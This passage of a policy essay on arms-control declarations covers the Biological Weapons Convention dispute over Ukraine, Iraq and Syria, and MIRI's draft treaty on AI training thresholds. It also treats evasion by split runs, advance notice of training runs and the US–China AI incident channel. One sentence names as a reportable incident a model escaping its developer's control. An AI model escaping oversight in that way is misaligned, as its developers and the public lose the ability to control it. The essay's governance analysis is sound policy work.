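| Supported the Convention without taking sides | 12 |
| Made no public statement | 25 |
| Accused | 2 |

Russia then asked the Security Council to set up a commission of its 15 members, which would have had about four weeks to investigate and report. On 2 November 2022 China and Russia voted for the proposal, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the ten other members abstained. The proposal failed because it needed nine votes in favour. According to Zanders, the ten had agreed among themselves to abstain. Some had open doubts about the allegations, while others were wary of setting a precedent.

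UN disarmament officials have said repeatedly that they know of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, but they have no power to investigate. Ukraine's published returns did little to quiet Russia, which dismissed the UN's statements because the officials relied on returns they could not verify. According to Zanders, though, the same statements mattered a good deal to the states that abstained. If so, the returns may have indirectly helped Ukraine with those states, though no one can say how much.

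### Which discrepancies were good evidence

In North Korea and Syria, physical samples did not match what the state had declared. An honest state can easily make a typing mistake, but it cannot easily produce plutonium of the wrong age or traces of sarin in a workshop where it never handled sarin. International inspectors collected the samples, so neutral governments did not have to rely on American claims. The United States' open hostility to both countries did not make the charges false.

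In Iraq, the main discrepancies were between the declaration and incomplete records. Iraq could not prove what had happened to 6,500 bombs, as would be expected if it had hidden them, but also if it had secretly destroyed weapons and kept poor records. In the earlier example of a hundred data centres, this would be evidence that innocent and guilty owners were both quite likely to produce, so it should not have changed anyone's estimate by much. The gap in the American returns was even weaker evidence, because it was a difference between the returns and what Russia thought they should contain.

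A false declaration should become evidence against the state that made it, since that is what makes lying risky. North Korea's declaration was useful because it made a definite claim about one batch of fuel, which a laboratory could test. If North Korea had declared only "some nuclear research", the samples could not have contradicted it. A detailed declaration is therefore riskier for a liar than a vague one. For an honest state, detail is risky mainly if its records are poor or its accuser has bad information.

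### Why famous failures cannot give the failure rate

When a declaration prevents an accusation, there is usually nothing for historians to record. An official reads the declaration, finds an innocent explanation for a suspicious building, and moves on. Suppose governments file 1,000 declarations, and two lead to false accusations that reach the Security Council. If the other 998 prevented 60 false accusations, the system did far more good than harm, and if they prevented none, it did only harm, but historians would record the same two cases either way.

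The four cases above are famous because they went badly or involved frightening weapons, so they cannot show how often declarations cause trouble. Routine experience is much more encouraging. Blix told the Security Council that errors in nuclear reports are common and that closer investigation normally clears them up. The OPCW resolves trade mismatches in much the same way. But this evidence is biased towards reassurance, because most of those reports come from states that nobody wants to accuse. For AI, we would need to know how often declarations cause trouble between hostile states when they concern something both consider vital, and there have been too few of those to calculate a rate.

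Successful lies are also missing from the record. Inspectors had long suspected that Syria was hiding weapons, but they could not prove it until the government fell. If Assad had stayed in power and his officials had been more careful, historians might now count his declaration as a modest success.

It is also hard to tell whether a declaration caused the accusation that followed. Without the American returns, Russia's paper would still have had 16 of its 17 paragraphs. If Iraq had filed nothing, the Bush administration would probably have found another argument for war, and the missing declaration would have been an even clearer breach. In both cases the accuser was already committed, and the declaration mostly supplied extra material. Greater openness may not discourage such an accuser either. Zanders describes a laboratory in Georgia, also built with American money, that hosted foreign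 experts in 2018 to show that it had nothing to hide, but Russian accusations against it continued.

Records of private consultations would give historians better evidence, because they would show how often a government raised a suspicion, got an answer and let the matter drop. Many of these records are secret, partly because governments found it easier to drop a matter in private.

### What the harmful cases have in common

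The wording of Resolution 1441 left Iraq little room for honest mistakes. Even if only one page in 10,000 contained an error, a 12,000-page declaration would have about a 70 per cent chance of containing at least one. American officials were complaining about missing weapons, not typing errors, but the Justice Department's reading made any omission potentially dangerous. That reading also discouraged corrections, because a state that corrects an omission admits that it made one. Syria, by contrast, could amend its declaration year after year without automatic punishment, which was fairer to states that made honest mistakes but also helped Assad to stall.

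An accusation can do harm even when omissions carry no penalty, as with the biological returns, but a harsh penalty makes the consequences more serious. Russia's complaint about the returns led to some unpleasant meetings, whereas the American complaint about Iraq's declaration became part of the argument for a war.

Missing records were a problem in both cases. Iraq had destroyed weapons without inspectors present and could not prove it eleven years later. The Odessa institute could not say why it kept so many similar tubes. Both failures left the accuser with a question that the accused could not fully answer, though neither was evidence of a current weapons programme. A state that plans to declare its activities would be wise to start keeping records years before anyone asks for them, and to let outsiders watch when it destroys something. Reconstructing what a data centre was doing years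 ago could be even harder, because computation leaves no physical waste to sample and operators routinely delete old logs.

Neither case had a judge whose verdict the accuser had to accept. Skilled inspectors were working in Iraq, but when Blix told the Council on 7 March 2003 that the remaining work would take months, Washington was not willing to wait. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. Zanders quotes the arms control expert Jozef Goldblat, who pointed out in 1972 that direct consultation between states is "redundant" among friends and "inoperative" between countries at war. The Cuban complaint of 1997 also ended without a conclusion, which the chairman blamed on its technical complexity and the time since the flight.

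A competent judge would have given neutral states something better to rely on than the claims of the two sides, though it would not have satisfied every government. North Korea accused the IAEA of joining a plot against it, and Russia would probably have rejected an unfavourable report on the laboratories. In 2022 there was no such judge, so neutral states had to find their own way to assess the accusation. Several abstaining members said after the vote that an accuser who has failed to convince one international body should bring new evidence to the next, but Russia had brought the Council essentially the same 310-page dossier.

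Russia also kept adding new allegations during the September meeting, so the United States and Ukraine could never answer a complete list. At a working group in August 2023, Russian diplomats said that their questions were still open because the September meeting had reached no consensus, and that Russia could restart the procedure whenever it had new evidence.

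## Which AI activities could be agreed in advance to be harmless?

Some of the disputes over laboratories and missing records might have been shorter if the states had agreed beforehand on what they would not treat as suspicious. States that limit AI could agree on categories of harmless activity. They could define these by size, such as training runs below a certain number of FLOP; by purpose, such as weather forecasting or serving an existing model to customers; or by method, such as training that uses only well-known techniques. Size is the easiest to put in a treaty because it is a number. But any threshold would soon be too high, because AI developers keep getting more out of the same amount of computation.

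### What the institute's draft leaves alone

The most detailed attempt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley, California, that wants governments to halt work on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a full agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would limit the size of training runs, concentrate most AI chips in declared sites, and restrict research into better training methods. The basic rules go by size:

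| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | No notice or approval |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Report beforehand, approval and monitoring |
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Ban, unless the coalition grants an exception |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |
| Clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents | No registration |
| Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Registration and monitoring |

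A small cluster stays exempt unless its owner links it to other clusters, moves it between sites to avoid monitoring, or uses it for prohibited training. People may keep using models of any size trained before the agreement. The coalition's technical staff may also grant exceptions for safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, some of which could exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, stays legal if it does not advance general abilities. For training above 10^22 FLOP, developers may use only techniques on an approved list.

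MIRI would rather limit what models can do, but nobody knows that until training is over, according to its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. Developers can estimate a training run's FLOP before they start, and are unlikely to exceed a limit by accident. FLOP is only a rough guide to danger, because better data or methods can make a smaller run produce a more capable model. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) found experts divided on the role of training compute, though they generally wanted several types of threshold, each with its own purpose.

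### From sixteen chips to a data centre

The 16-chip limit works by making a forbidden run very slow. An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so at 50 per cent utilisation the cluster manages

16 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.5 ≈ 7.9 × 10^15 FLOP a second

It reaches 10^22 FLOP after about 1.26 million seconds, or 15 days, and 10^24 after four years. Bigger clusters get there much sooner:

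| H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 days | 4 years |
| 10,000 | 34 minutes | 2.3 days |
| 140,000 | 2.4 minutes | 4 hours |

The last row shows the 200-megawatt site from the satellite photograph. It could exceed the ban's limit in an afternoon, so its owner cannot claim it is harmless because of its size and has to base the claim on purpose or method.

Scher and colleagues give shorter times for 16 chips, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. Their definition counts the actual operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer can't halve its total by switching formats. But two honest experts who assume different formats will disagree by a factor of two about how long a run should take. Developers can easily prevent this by stating the format in their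 declarations.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would break the limit by accident. Deliberate violations would be harder to detect at smaller sites. According to the draft's commentary, sites with 100,000 chips should be easy to find and those with 10,000 probably would be too, but detection is uncertain at 1,000 and unlikely below 100. MIRI concedes that clusters of 16 probably can't be reliably monitored. So although an honest state knows exactly what it may own without registration, its rivals have little means of confirming that it owns no more.

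Article II of the draft could help a hostile accuser, because it requires the parties to assume that any AI development exceeding the limits without authorisation is aimed at superintelligence. Suppose a company has approval for a run of 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and a hardware fault forces it to repeat 2 per cent of the work. The total comes to 1.01 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above the ban's threshold, and Article II allows no margin for error. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same presumption and permits sabotage or military attacks on AI hardware as a last resort. It allows such attacks only to prevent superintelligence, and not as "a pretext for territorial acquisition". But a government that may presume the aim from an overrun could easily claim that it was preventing superintelligence.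 A margin of 5 or 10 per cent, with a duty to report any overrun, would reduce safety very little, because nobody knows the dangerous level that precisely.

### Reinforcement learning and repeated fine-tuning

The draft defines a training run as any computation that optimises a model's internal numbers. It explicitly includes reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, often for a particular task, so a developer can't avoid the limits by calling reinforcement learning "inference". But the definition doesn't settle how much of the computation in a run counts towards the limits. Suppose a developer uses 3 × 10^23 FLOP on reinforcement learning for an existing model, 80 per cent of it to generate trial answers and 20 per cent to adjust the model. The run is three times the limit for further training if inspectors count everything, but legal with approval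 if they count only the adjustments, which come to 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

The safer rule is to count producing trial answers as part of training, since the model could not learn without them. But inspectors would then have to connect that work to the training that uses the answers, which may run somewhere else. The draft suggests using slow cables between chips to allow inference but prevent training, because training with 2025 methods needs much more bandwidth. Slow cables would do little to stop a site from producing trial answers for a model in another building, and from outside that site would look like an ordinary chatbot service.

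Fine-tuning raises a different difficulty, which is that small runs can add up to a large one. By mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't stop people from using these models and try only to prevent large changes to them, so their draft limits each fine-tuning run to 10^23 FLOP. A developer could carry out eleven runs of 9.5 × 10^21 FLOP on the same model, none of them large enough to need notice, and exceed 10^23 in total. The draft's definitions don't settle whether the eleven count as one. The EU's AI Act avoids this doubt by counting the cumulative computation behind a model, according to the European Commission's guidelines (2025). The draft would be better if it did the same, both to stop cheating and because a company that improves its chatbot every week needs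 to know whether it is obeying the rules or, in a rival's eyes, splitting up a forbidden run.

### Many small clusters

The 16-chip limit covers chips that share a building, have a fast connection between them, or work together over a network, so linking small clusters for a big training run already breaks the rules. But the owner of one small cluster could evade enforcement by denying that it belonged to anything larger, as MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) points out. In April 2026 MIRI therefore changed its definition to count memory as well as speed, so that any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s needs registration. By its estimate, this nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a leading model on scattered machines. MIRI also relies on whistleblowers, since such a scheme would need many technicians.

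*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares the tactic to the way money launderers divide deposits to stay below a bank's reporting limit, and warns that large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade. It also cites a sceptic, Mueller, who argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require control of all such computing, which he considers unrealistic at best. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* that training over the internet is growing about twentyfold a year, but doubts that its developers will gather enough computing power to match the leading companies this decade. However, the draft's ban begins far below the computing power those companies use, so decentralized training could reach the banned level without matching them.

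Exempting small clusters also leaves room for accusations about their combined computing power. Suppose a country has 1,000 university departments, each with an exempt cluster of 15 H100s. Together, these 15,000 chips could in theory pass 10^24 FLOP in less than two days if they worked as one. Even with no sign that the clusters were linked, a hostile government could publish the total and demand proof that they weren't. No inspection could completely prove that, just as no search could completely rule out hidden sites.

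### When better methods outdate a number

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study from the same institute, cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lower rate, a model that needs 10^24 FLOP when states sign an agreement would need only 10^22 about four years later, and nobody would have to report it. At the higher rate, the same drop would take just over 13 months.

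This is the main reason the draft restricts research as well as training. Even so, progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold. The draft therefore lets the head of the coalition's technical body change a threshold immediately if delay would be dangerous. The change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both accept it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found proposed thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, and calls to revise them every year or even every couple of months.

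Frequent revision of the reporting limit can put honest developers in violation. If the coalition cuts the limit from 10^22 to 10^21, a laboratory halfway through a run of 5 × 10^21 will have an unreported run. A fair rule, published before any such case arises, would let the laboratory report late without penalty.

### Weather, drugs and chatbots

Traditional weather forecasting is still a natural candidate for a harmless category. Scientific simulations often use 64-bit numbers, while developers mostly train AI with 16-bit or 8-bit ones. The draft would let inspectors restrict the number formats available on chips, which could make training very slow without affecting simulations. It also asks states to avoid housing AI chips with unrelated computers, though according to its commentary this may not be worth the trouble.

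*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists several other ways to deal with non-AI work in AI data centres. The owner could move it to ordinary processors, or inspectors could examine the code or the pattern in which data moves between chips. If the work isn't secret, the owner could show inspectors everything, which a weather service could probably agree to but a weapons laboratory could not. The paper also suggests doing the same task with a neural network, so that inspectors can check it as they would other AI work. This is an odd remedy for a state that wants to look harmless, because the state may have to train the network first, and the training would count towards the limits.

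Weather forecasters increasingly use trained AI models, so labeling a computation "weather" no longer rules out AI. Inspectors could check whether a computation fits a category such as "physical simulation in 64-bit numbers".

Drug design is a weaker candidate because the label describes only the owner's intent, and a model that is good at designing medicines may also help someone design a poison. The draft permits drug discovery that does not advance general abilities, but that condition is meant to prevent superintelligence. A narrow model could meet it and still be useful for making weapons.

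Barnett would leave the serving of existing models alone, but only while none of them is "catastrophically dangerous", a term that includes models able to give substantial help in developing dangerous ones. Until then, serving seems to be the safest category, since it produces no new model. Once such a model exists, limits on cluster size are no longer enough either. Training the model may take 10,000 chips or more, but running it takes only a few, so a cluster below the 16-chip limit might be enough. Inspectors would then have to look for forbidden tasks, or check that chips run only approved models.

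In November 2025 MIRI judged that the leading models were not yet dangerous in this sense, though it saw anecdotal evidence that they were speeding up research inside AI companies. That evidence has since become much stronger, so "running existing models" is too broad a category to agree on now. A dated list of named models that the parties have tested and accepted would be easier to defend. The list would still need review, because some models become more capable when they run for longer on each problem.

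### Approved methods

The draft's list of approved techniques is meant to keep a compute threshold from going out of date. If developers may use only methods that existed before the agreement, 10^23 FLOP should produce roughly the same capability in five years as it does at the start. An unfamiliar technique in the code would also give inspectors evidence of forbidden research.

The disadvantage of this category is that outsiders cannot see which method a developer is using. To benefit from it, a developer has to show its training code and data to the coalition's staff under supervision, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing. Many companies would regard that as giving their best ideas to a competitor. The list does not cover runs below 10^22 FLOP, so a secret improvement could begin in runs that small.

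### A place to hide

A violator like the one with the false weather centre could use any harmless category as cover, which is a serious objection to categories that consist only of a label.

A violator is less able to hide banned work in a category agreed to be harmless if the category carries conditions and an expiry date. For example, states might agree that simulation using 64-bit numbers at a named site is harmless for two years, provided that inspectors may examine the code twice a year at short notice. A violator would then have to keep up a real simulation that inspectors could test, and the category would lapse unless the parties renewed it. An honest state can breach any condition by mistake, so a few measurable conditions are better than a long list.

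If categories expire, a hostile state could refuse to renew one and so make a rival's routine work suspicious overnight. Under the November 2025 draft, either the United States or China can veto an exception. The earlier version required a two-thirds vote of a 15-member council and treated a reported run as approved if the agency did not respond within 30 days. Those rules make it harder for one government to obstruct another. But a veto has one advantage, which is that a rival that could have blocked an exception and didn't will look foolish if it later calls the same activity a violation. Perhaps the best arrangement would require both powers' consent to create a category but only a majority of a larger council to renew it.

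### Are the limits too low?

The draft's thresholds are well below those in existing laws. The EU presumes "systemic risk" only above 10^25 FLOP, and California's law on frontier models starts at 10^26. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. One critic calculated that 16 chips would need nearly 2,000 years to match the largest training runs, which used 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The critic argued that because those runs had caused no catastrophe, unregistered clusters of about 64 chips would be safe for 50 years, even if methods became ten times more efficient.

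MIRI replies that nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take, and that a driver who knows there is a cliff somewhere ahead in the fog should brake. It also expected models of a given size to improve during the one or two years before any agreement took effect. If danger begins near the present frontier, the critic's limit is reasonable. Another commentator suspects that 10^20 FLOP might be enough for superintelligence. One H100 at full speed could supply that in 28 hours, so no inspection system could enforce a limit that low.

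Low reporting limits could also lead to more false accusations. The institute estimates that a 10^24 run costs about a million dollars, so a 10^22 run should cost roughly $10,000, which many university departments and small companies can afford. If thousands of them had to report every such run and wait for American and Chinese inspectors to approve it, the coalition would receive a great many minor declarations from inexperienced people. The chemical industry's experience suggests that many of these would contain errors. A limit of 10^23 would produce far fewer declarations, but it would also let larger experiments go unseen.

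### Closed lists and general tests

States could define harmless activities by a general test, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does with its "purposes not prohibited", instead of listing them one by one. For AI, the obvious test is whether a model is general-purpose. The EU combines this test with a threshold for training compute. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The law firm Freshfields stresses that the threshold is only indicative. A model that only transcribes speech doesn't count as general-purpose even if its training exceeded the threshold, and a model with broad abilities may count even if its training used less compute.

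That flexibility is sensible in the EU, where the Commission applies the test and courts can overrule it. Between rivals with no judge that both accept, it leaves a lot of room for accusations. Any large model might turn out to do more than its owner says, and "broad" has no agreed meaning. The institute's draft has the same weakness where it permits research that "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". Experts could honestly disagree for years about whether a robot's control system advances such capabilities.

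A closed list makes it harder for a hostile state to make false accusations, because it has to claim that a rival exceeded a numerical limit or broke a stated condition, and inspectors can check either claim. The list will always be somewhat behind the technology, so states should not treat an activity as a violation just because it isn't listed yet. The general test is still useful for deciding what to add to the list and what to remove. If a government believes that speech models have become too capable, it can propose removing them from the list, but it can't charge a rival with a violation for running one while the list allowed it.

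## What would an advance notice of a large training run say, and to whom would it go?

A training run too large for any agreed harmless category would need its own explanation before it starts. The notice could fit on one page and list the site, starting dates, rough size, purpose and someone to call. No treaty yet obliges one state to send such a notice to another. But governments have asked companies for something similar, and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents that might one day carry these notices too.

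### What governments have asked of companies

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 required American companies to tell the federal government about current or planned training runs using more than 10^26 FLOP, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Companies also had to report how they protected the finished model and how it did in safety tests. Anyone who acquired or owned a cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second also had to report its location and total computing power. That is about 100,000 H100s, so the 200-megawatt site in the satellite photograph would have had to be reported. A training run there could have passed 10^26 FLOP in three weeks.

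In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make these reports quarterly. Each report would have covered current activity and plans for the next six months, and the department expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds. A run planned at short notice could still have started before it was reported. If a company decided on a run on 20 April and began it on 1 June, its report would have been due on 15 July, six weeks after the start.

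President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the quarterly rule never took effect. A rival relying on such reports would have lost them overnight for reasons unrelated to any violation. An agreement between states would need something like the 12 months' notice of withdrawal required by the 1988 missile agreement.

The European Union's AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 FLOP threshold or learning that it will meet it. In its guidelines, the Commission asks companies to estimate the total before the main training run begins, and it accepts estimates within 30 per cent. The Commission should therefore often receive notice before training begins, but a company that settles its plans on the eve of training may lawfully wait until day 13. The photographed site would have passed the threshold on about day 2. The duty began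 in August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce it from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Most other rules apply when a company releases a model. California requires developers to publish a report with each new frontier model. A US Senate bill from September 2025, by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make developers of models above 10^26 FLOP join a federal testing programme before release. Karson and Koh write in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, oversees security assessments before release, and that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreements with the main American developers to test their models before release. These rules may work well for consumers, but a rival watching a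 data centre will become suspicious months before there is a model to release.

Domestic rules also matter to diplomacy because a government can't pass on what its companies haven't told it. The United States would need a reliable way to learn about planned training runs before it could promise to notify China.

### What the notice would contain

Suppose two rivals agree to ban training runs above 10^27 FLOP and to give notice of any run above 10^26. A company plans a run of 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP at the photographed site, which would take about 52 days with all 140,000 H100s. Its government might send this:

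| Field | Example | What it reassures a rival about | What it reveals to a competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Coordinates of the 200-megawatt site | The activity at this building has a declared explanation | Where the most valuable work is |
| Start window | 1–14 March | A jump in power use in March is no surprise | Roughly when a new model may appear |
| Expected FLOP | 1–3 × 10^26 | The run should stay well below the ban | How much the company is spending |
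| Purpose category | General-purpose commercial model | The run is not for a weapons programme | The company's plans, or an army's interest |
| Responsible body | The company, and an office in its government | Somebody can answer questions | Which companies work closely with the state |

The site is the most useful field and perhaps the most sensitive. Under the 1988 agreement, a state can describe a submarine's launch area as a quarter of an ocean, because the other side will see the launch anyway. A training notice that named only a province would be nearly useless, because the rival couldn't tell which building it referred to. But an exact location helps spies and saboteurs, and it may help a government trying to restrict the other's access to chips. Lawder and Chiacu report that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened controls on advanced chips, including chips in overseas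 data centres that Chinese customers rent. A Chinese notice of a run at such a site would show American officials where to look. Beijing would be unlikely to send it unless Washington promised not to use notices to enforce export controls, and it might not believe the promise.

The declared size is harder to check than the site, but a rival can compare it with the site's power supply. With H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, the photographed site would need about 62 days to reach the top of the declared range and 207 days to reach the banned size. If it still seems to be training in August, the rival has a good reason to ask why. But with chips that do three times as much work per watt, the site could reach the banned size in 69 days, so the rival also needs to know the chip type from a register or some other source.

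Declaring an exact size would reveal more than necessary. Suppose the company declared 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP and later reported that the run took 52 days. A competitor who knew the number and type of chips could work out that utilisation was 40 per cent, which is a fair measure of the engineers' skill. With the range in the table, the competitor could conclude only that utilisation was between 16 and 48 per cent, which it could have guessed. The range would still reveal the approximate budget, which would be $100 million to $300 million at the earlier estimate of a million dollars for 10^24 FLOP, but outsiders can often guess that much from the size of the building.

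As with any compute limit, the total should include the trial answers in reinforcement learning.

The stated purpose is the least reliable field in the notice, since a violator would give the same harmless description as everyone else. It is still worth asking for because later evidence may contradict it. If a declared "commercial model" never reaches any customer, for example, others can ask what became of it. Armed forces will probably refuse to describe their models, so the form needs a "government use" category that requires no further detail. Choosing that category would draw some suspicion, but less than a commercial label later exposed as false.

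Naming the responsible body in the notice, with a working telephone number, could settle many misunderstandings. A rival's analyst who thinks the site has started early, for example, could call and get an answer in a day. The company should not answer directly, because an engineer might reveal too much or contradict the government by accident.

### How early to send it, and what to do when plans change

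Fourteen days' notice of a training run, the period in the 1989 agreement on bomber exercises, would probably be enough. A missile notice has to arrive at least 24 hours before the launch, but training moves more slowly, and officials need time to pass the notice to the analysts who study satellite photographs and perhaps to ask a question before the run begins. Six months' notice would give the rival more time to object or start a competing run, and a forecast that far ahead would often be wrong.

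The start window could also be fourteen days, because early faults in a new data centre, even a single bad network switch, can delay a launch. If the run won't begin within the window, the sender should give a new one.

Large training runs stop and restart all the time. Meta's engineers counted 466 interruptions in 54 days while they trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 H100s. That is nearly nine a day, and most were unplanned. If every restart needed a notice, the receiving office would soon stop reading them, and a forgotten one could look like concealment. It would be enough to send an update when

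- the total is likely to leave the declared range;
- the run moves to another site or adds one;
- the run stops for more than two weeks and then resumes.

The first of these would also cover months of reinforcement learning after the main run, so long as the total keeps accumulating. In the example, the company would have to send an update before passing 3 × 10^26 FLOP, even if it considered the extra work a separate project.

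Unlike a cancelled missile launch, a cancelled training run needs its own notice, because from outside it looks much the same as a run that produced a secret model. If the sender says nothing, the rival may wonder for years whether the sender is hiding a model.

When training ends, the government would send a closing report with the final date, the total as a range, and whether the company plans to train the model further. The report could also include a digital fingerprint of the training records, which is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Any later change to the file would almost certainly produce a different string. The fingerprint does not reveal the records, but if a dispute arises two years later, inspectors can use it to check that the records they receive are the ones the company had at the time. They would still have to find out whether the company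 had falsified those records.

### Who should receive it

The notice has to reach the rival state, which might otherwise misread the building. It should go to an office that is open around the clock and has orders to pass it to intelligence analysts. A notice is no help if it stays in a foreign ministry, as Norway's did before its rocket launch. An automatic receipt would let the sender prove that the notice arrived.

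However, a notice sent only to prevent misunderstanding should not require the rival's approval. If it did, every notice would become a negotiation, and governments would be tempted to send notices late or define runs so that they don't require notice. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft requires approval, but as part of a system of inspectors and limits.

Companies would reasonably resist publishing the whole notice, because competitors and investors would read it. But if only the rival government has a copy, neutral states can't know what the sender declared, and a hostile rival could deny receiving the notice or misquote it. An international secretariat could keep a copy, as the OPCW does with chemical declarations, and release it to other members in a dispute.

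Until such a body exists, the sending government could partly substitute for it by publishing a fingerprint of its notice on the day it sent the notice. If the rival made an accusation in June, the government could show the notice to neutral states, who could calculate the fingerprint themselves and confirm that the text dated from February. The government would need to add some random characters to the notice before calculating the fingerprint. Otherwise a competitor could try every plausible combination of site, dates and size until one produced the published fingerprint.

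### The American–Chinese incident channel

In May 2026, American and Chinese officials discussed AI guardrails at a summit in Beijing. Lawder's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026) reports that they planned a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said it was "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead, and thought Beijing wanted to talk because of that lead. Karson and Koh report that he expected discussion of the protocol to start within four to eight weeks. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that the talks were set for September, before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington.

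On 8 September, before the visit, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy the abilities of American models by collecting their answers (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). China called the charge groundless. On 20 September, Bessent announced that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*).

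The two governments agreed on the channel at the September summit but described it in different words. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) calls it a channel for "SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese State Council wrote "AI incidents", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article that quotes both statements. The governments probably mean the same thing, but many researchers use "superintelligence" only for AI far beyond human ability. If an ordinary model attacked a power grid, an official who didn't want to report it could say that it wasn't an SI incident.

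At the same summit, China and the US agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the AI dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (carried in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). China's public summary of the September agreement had not mentioned such testing. A week after the speech, the governments still hadn't said who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report, or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

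*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the leaders' meeting on 19 November left disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. Lawder and Chiacu's report of Bessent's CNBC interview the next day does not mention the incident channel. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Bessent describes the channel as a way for either government to quickly tell the other about a serious incident involving its models, such as a model escaping its developer's control or a criminal gang stealing one. Even if it worked fully, the channel would not provide advance notice of training runs. If a company trained a model for 52 days as planned, there would be no incident to report, and the rival with the satellite photograph would learn nothing from the channel.

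Christopher LaRoche, in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* argument summarised by EconoTimes, sees a risk even in warnings about incidents. Washington and Beijing have no shared criteria for when to send a warning and no common understanding of how to respond, so one of them could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University is more hopeful. He told Lim and Kok that the channel doesn't require trust, only a recognition that both countries are vulnerable, and that agreed contacts and categories of incident would help in the confusing first hours. The two views are compatible, because most of the benefit Sun expects depends on details that LaRoche finds missing.

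### What the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed

Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, published the most detailed public plan for such a channel between the May and September summits. They call their recommendations provisional. They would limit the channel to the two governments and to technical facts about shared dangers, such as malfunctions, theft of a model by outsiders, and unintended effects across borders. It would be voluntary, and neither side could use it to assign blame or collect intelligence.

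They define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent large-scale response. This definition excludes planned training runs and slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse. A rival also could not use the channel to ask whether a data centre was breaking an agreement.

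Civilian agencies would handle the notices, because political quarrels tend to disrupt military contacts first. The State Department could lead for the United States because it already hosts the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, and CAISI could provide technical help. For China, the foreign ministry could lead with help from the Cyberspace Administration, or the Cyberspace Administration could lead so that messages reached technical experts sooner.

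Karson and Koh expect Washington to worry that China will demand concessions in return for taking part, as it has with earlier channels. They answer that neither side can use the channel as leverage if both fear the same dangers. They see signs of such shared fear in an American executive order on frontier models, which followed Anthropic's limited release of its Mythos model, and in China's 2025 emergency plan, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Their argument is plausible for accidents but less persuasive for training notices, because the country that is behind may gain more from secrecy than the one that is ahead.

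Training notices would fit well with their recommendation that the two sides use the channel regularly between emergencies. If each country gave notice of ten large runs a year and sent a closing report for each, the offices would exchange at least 40 routine messages and find broken equipment or confused translations before a crisis.

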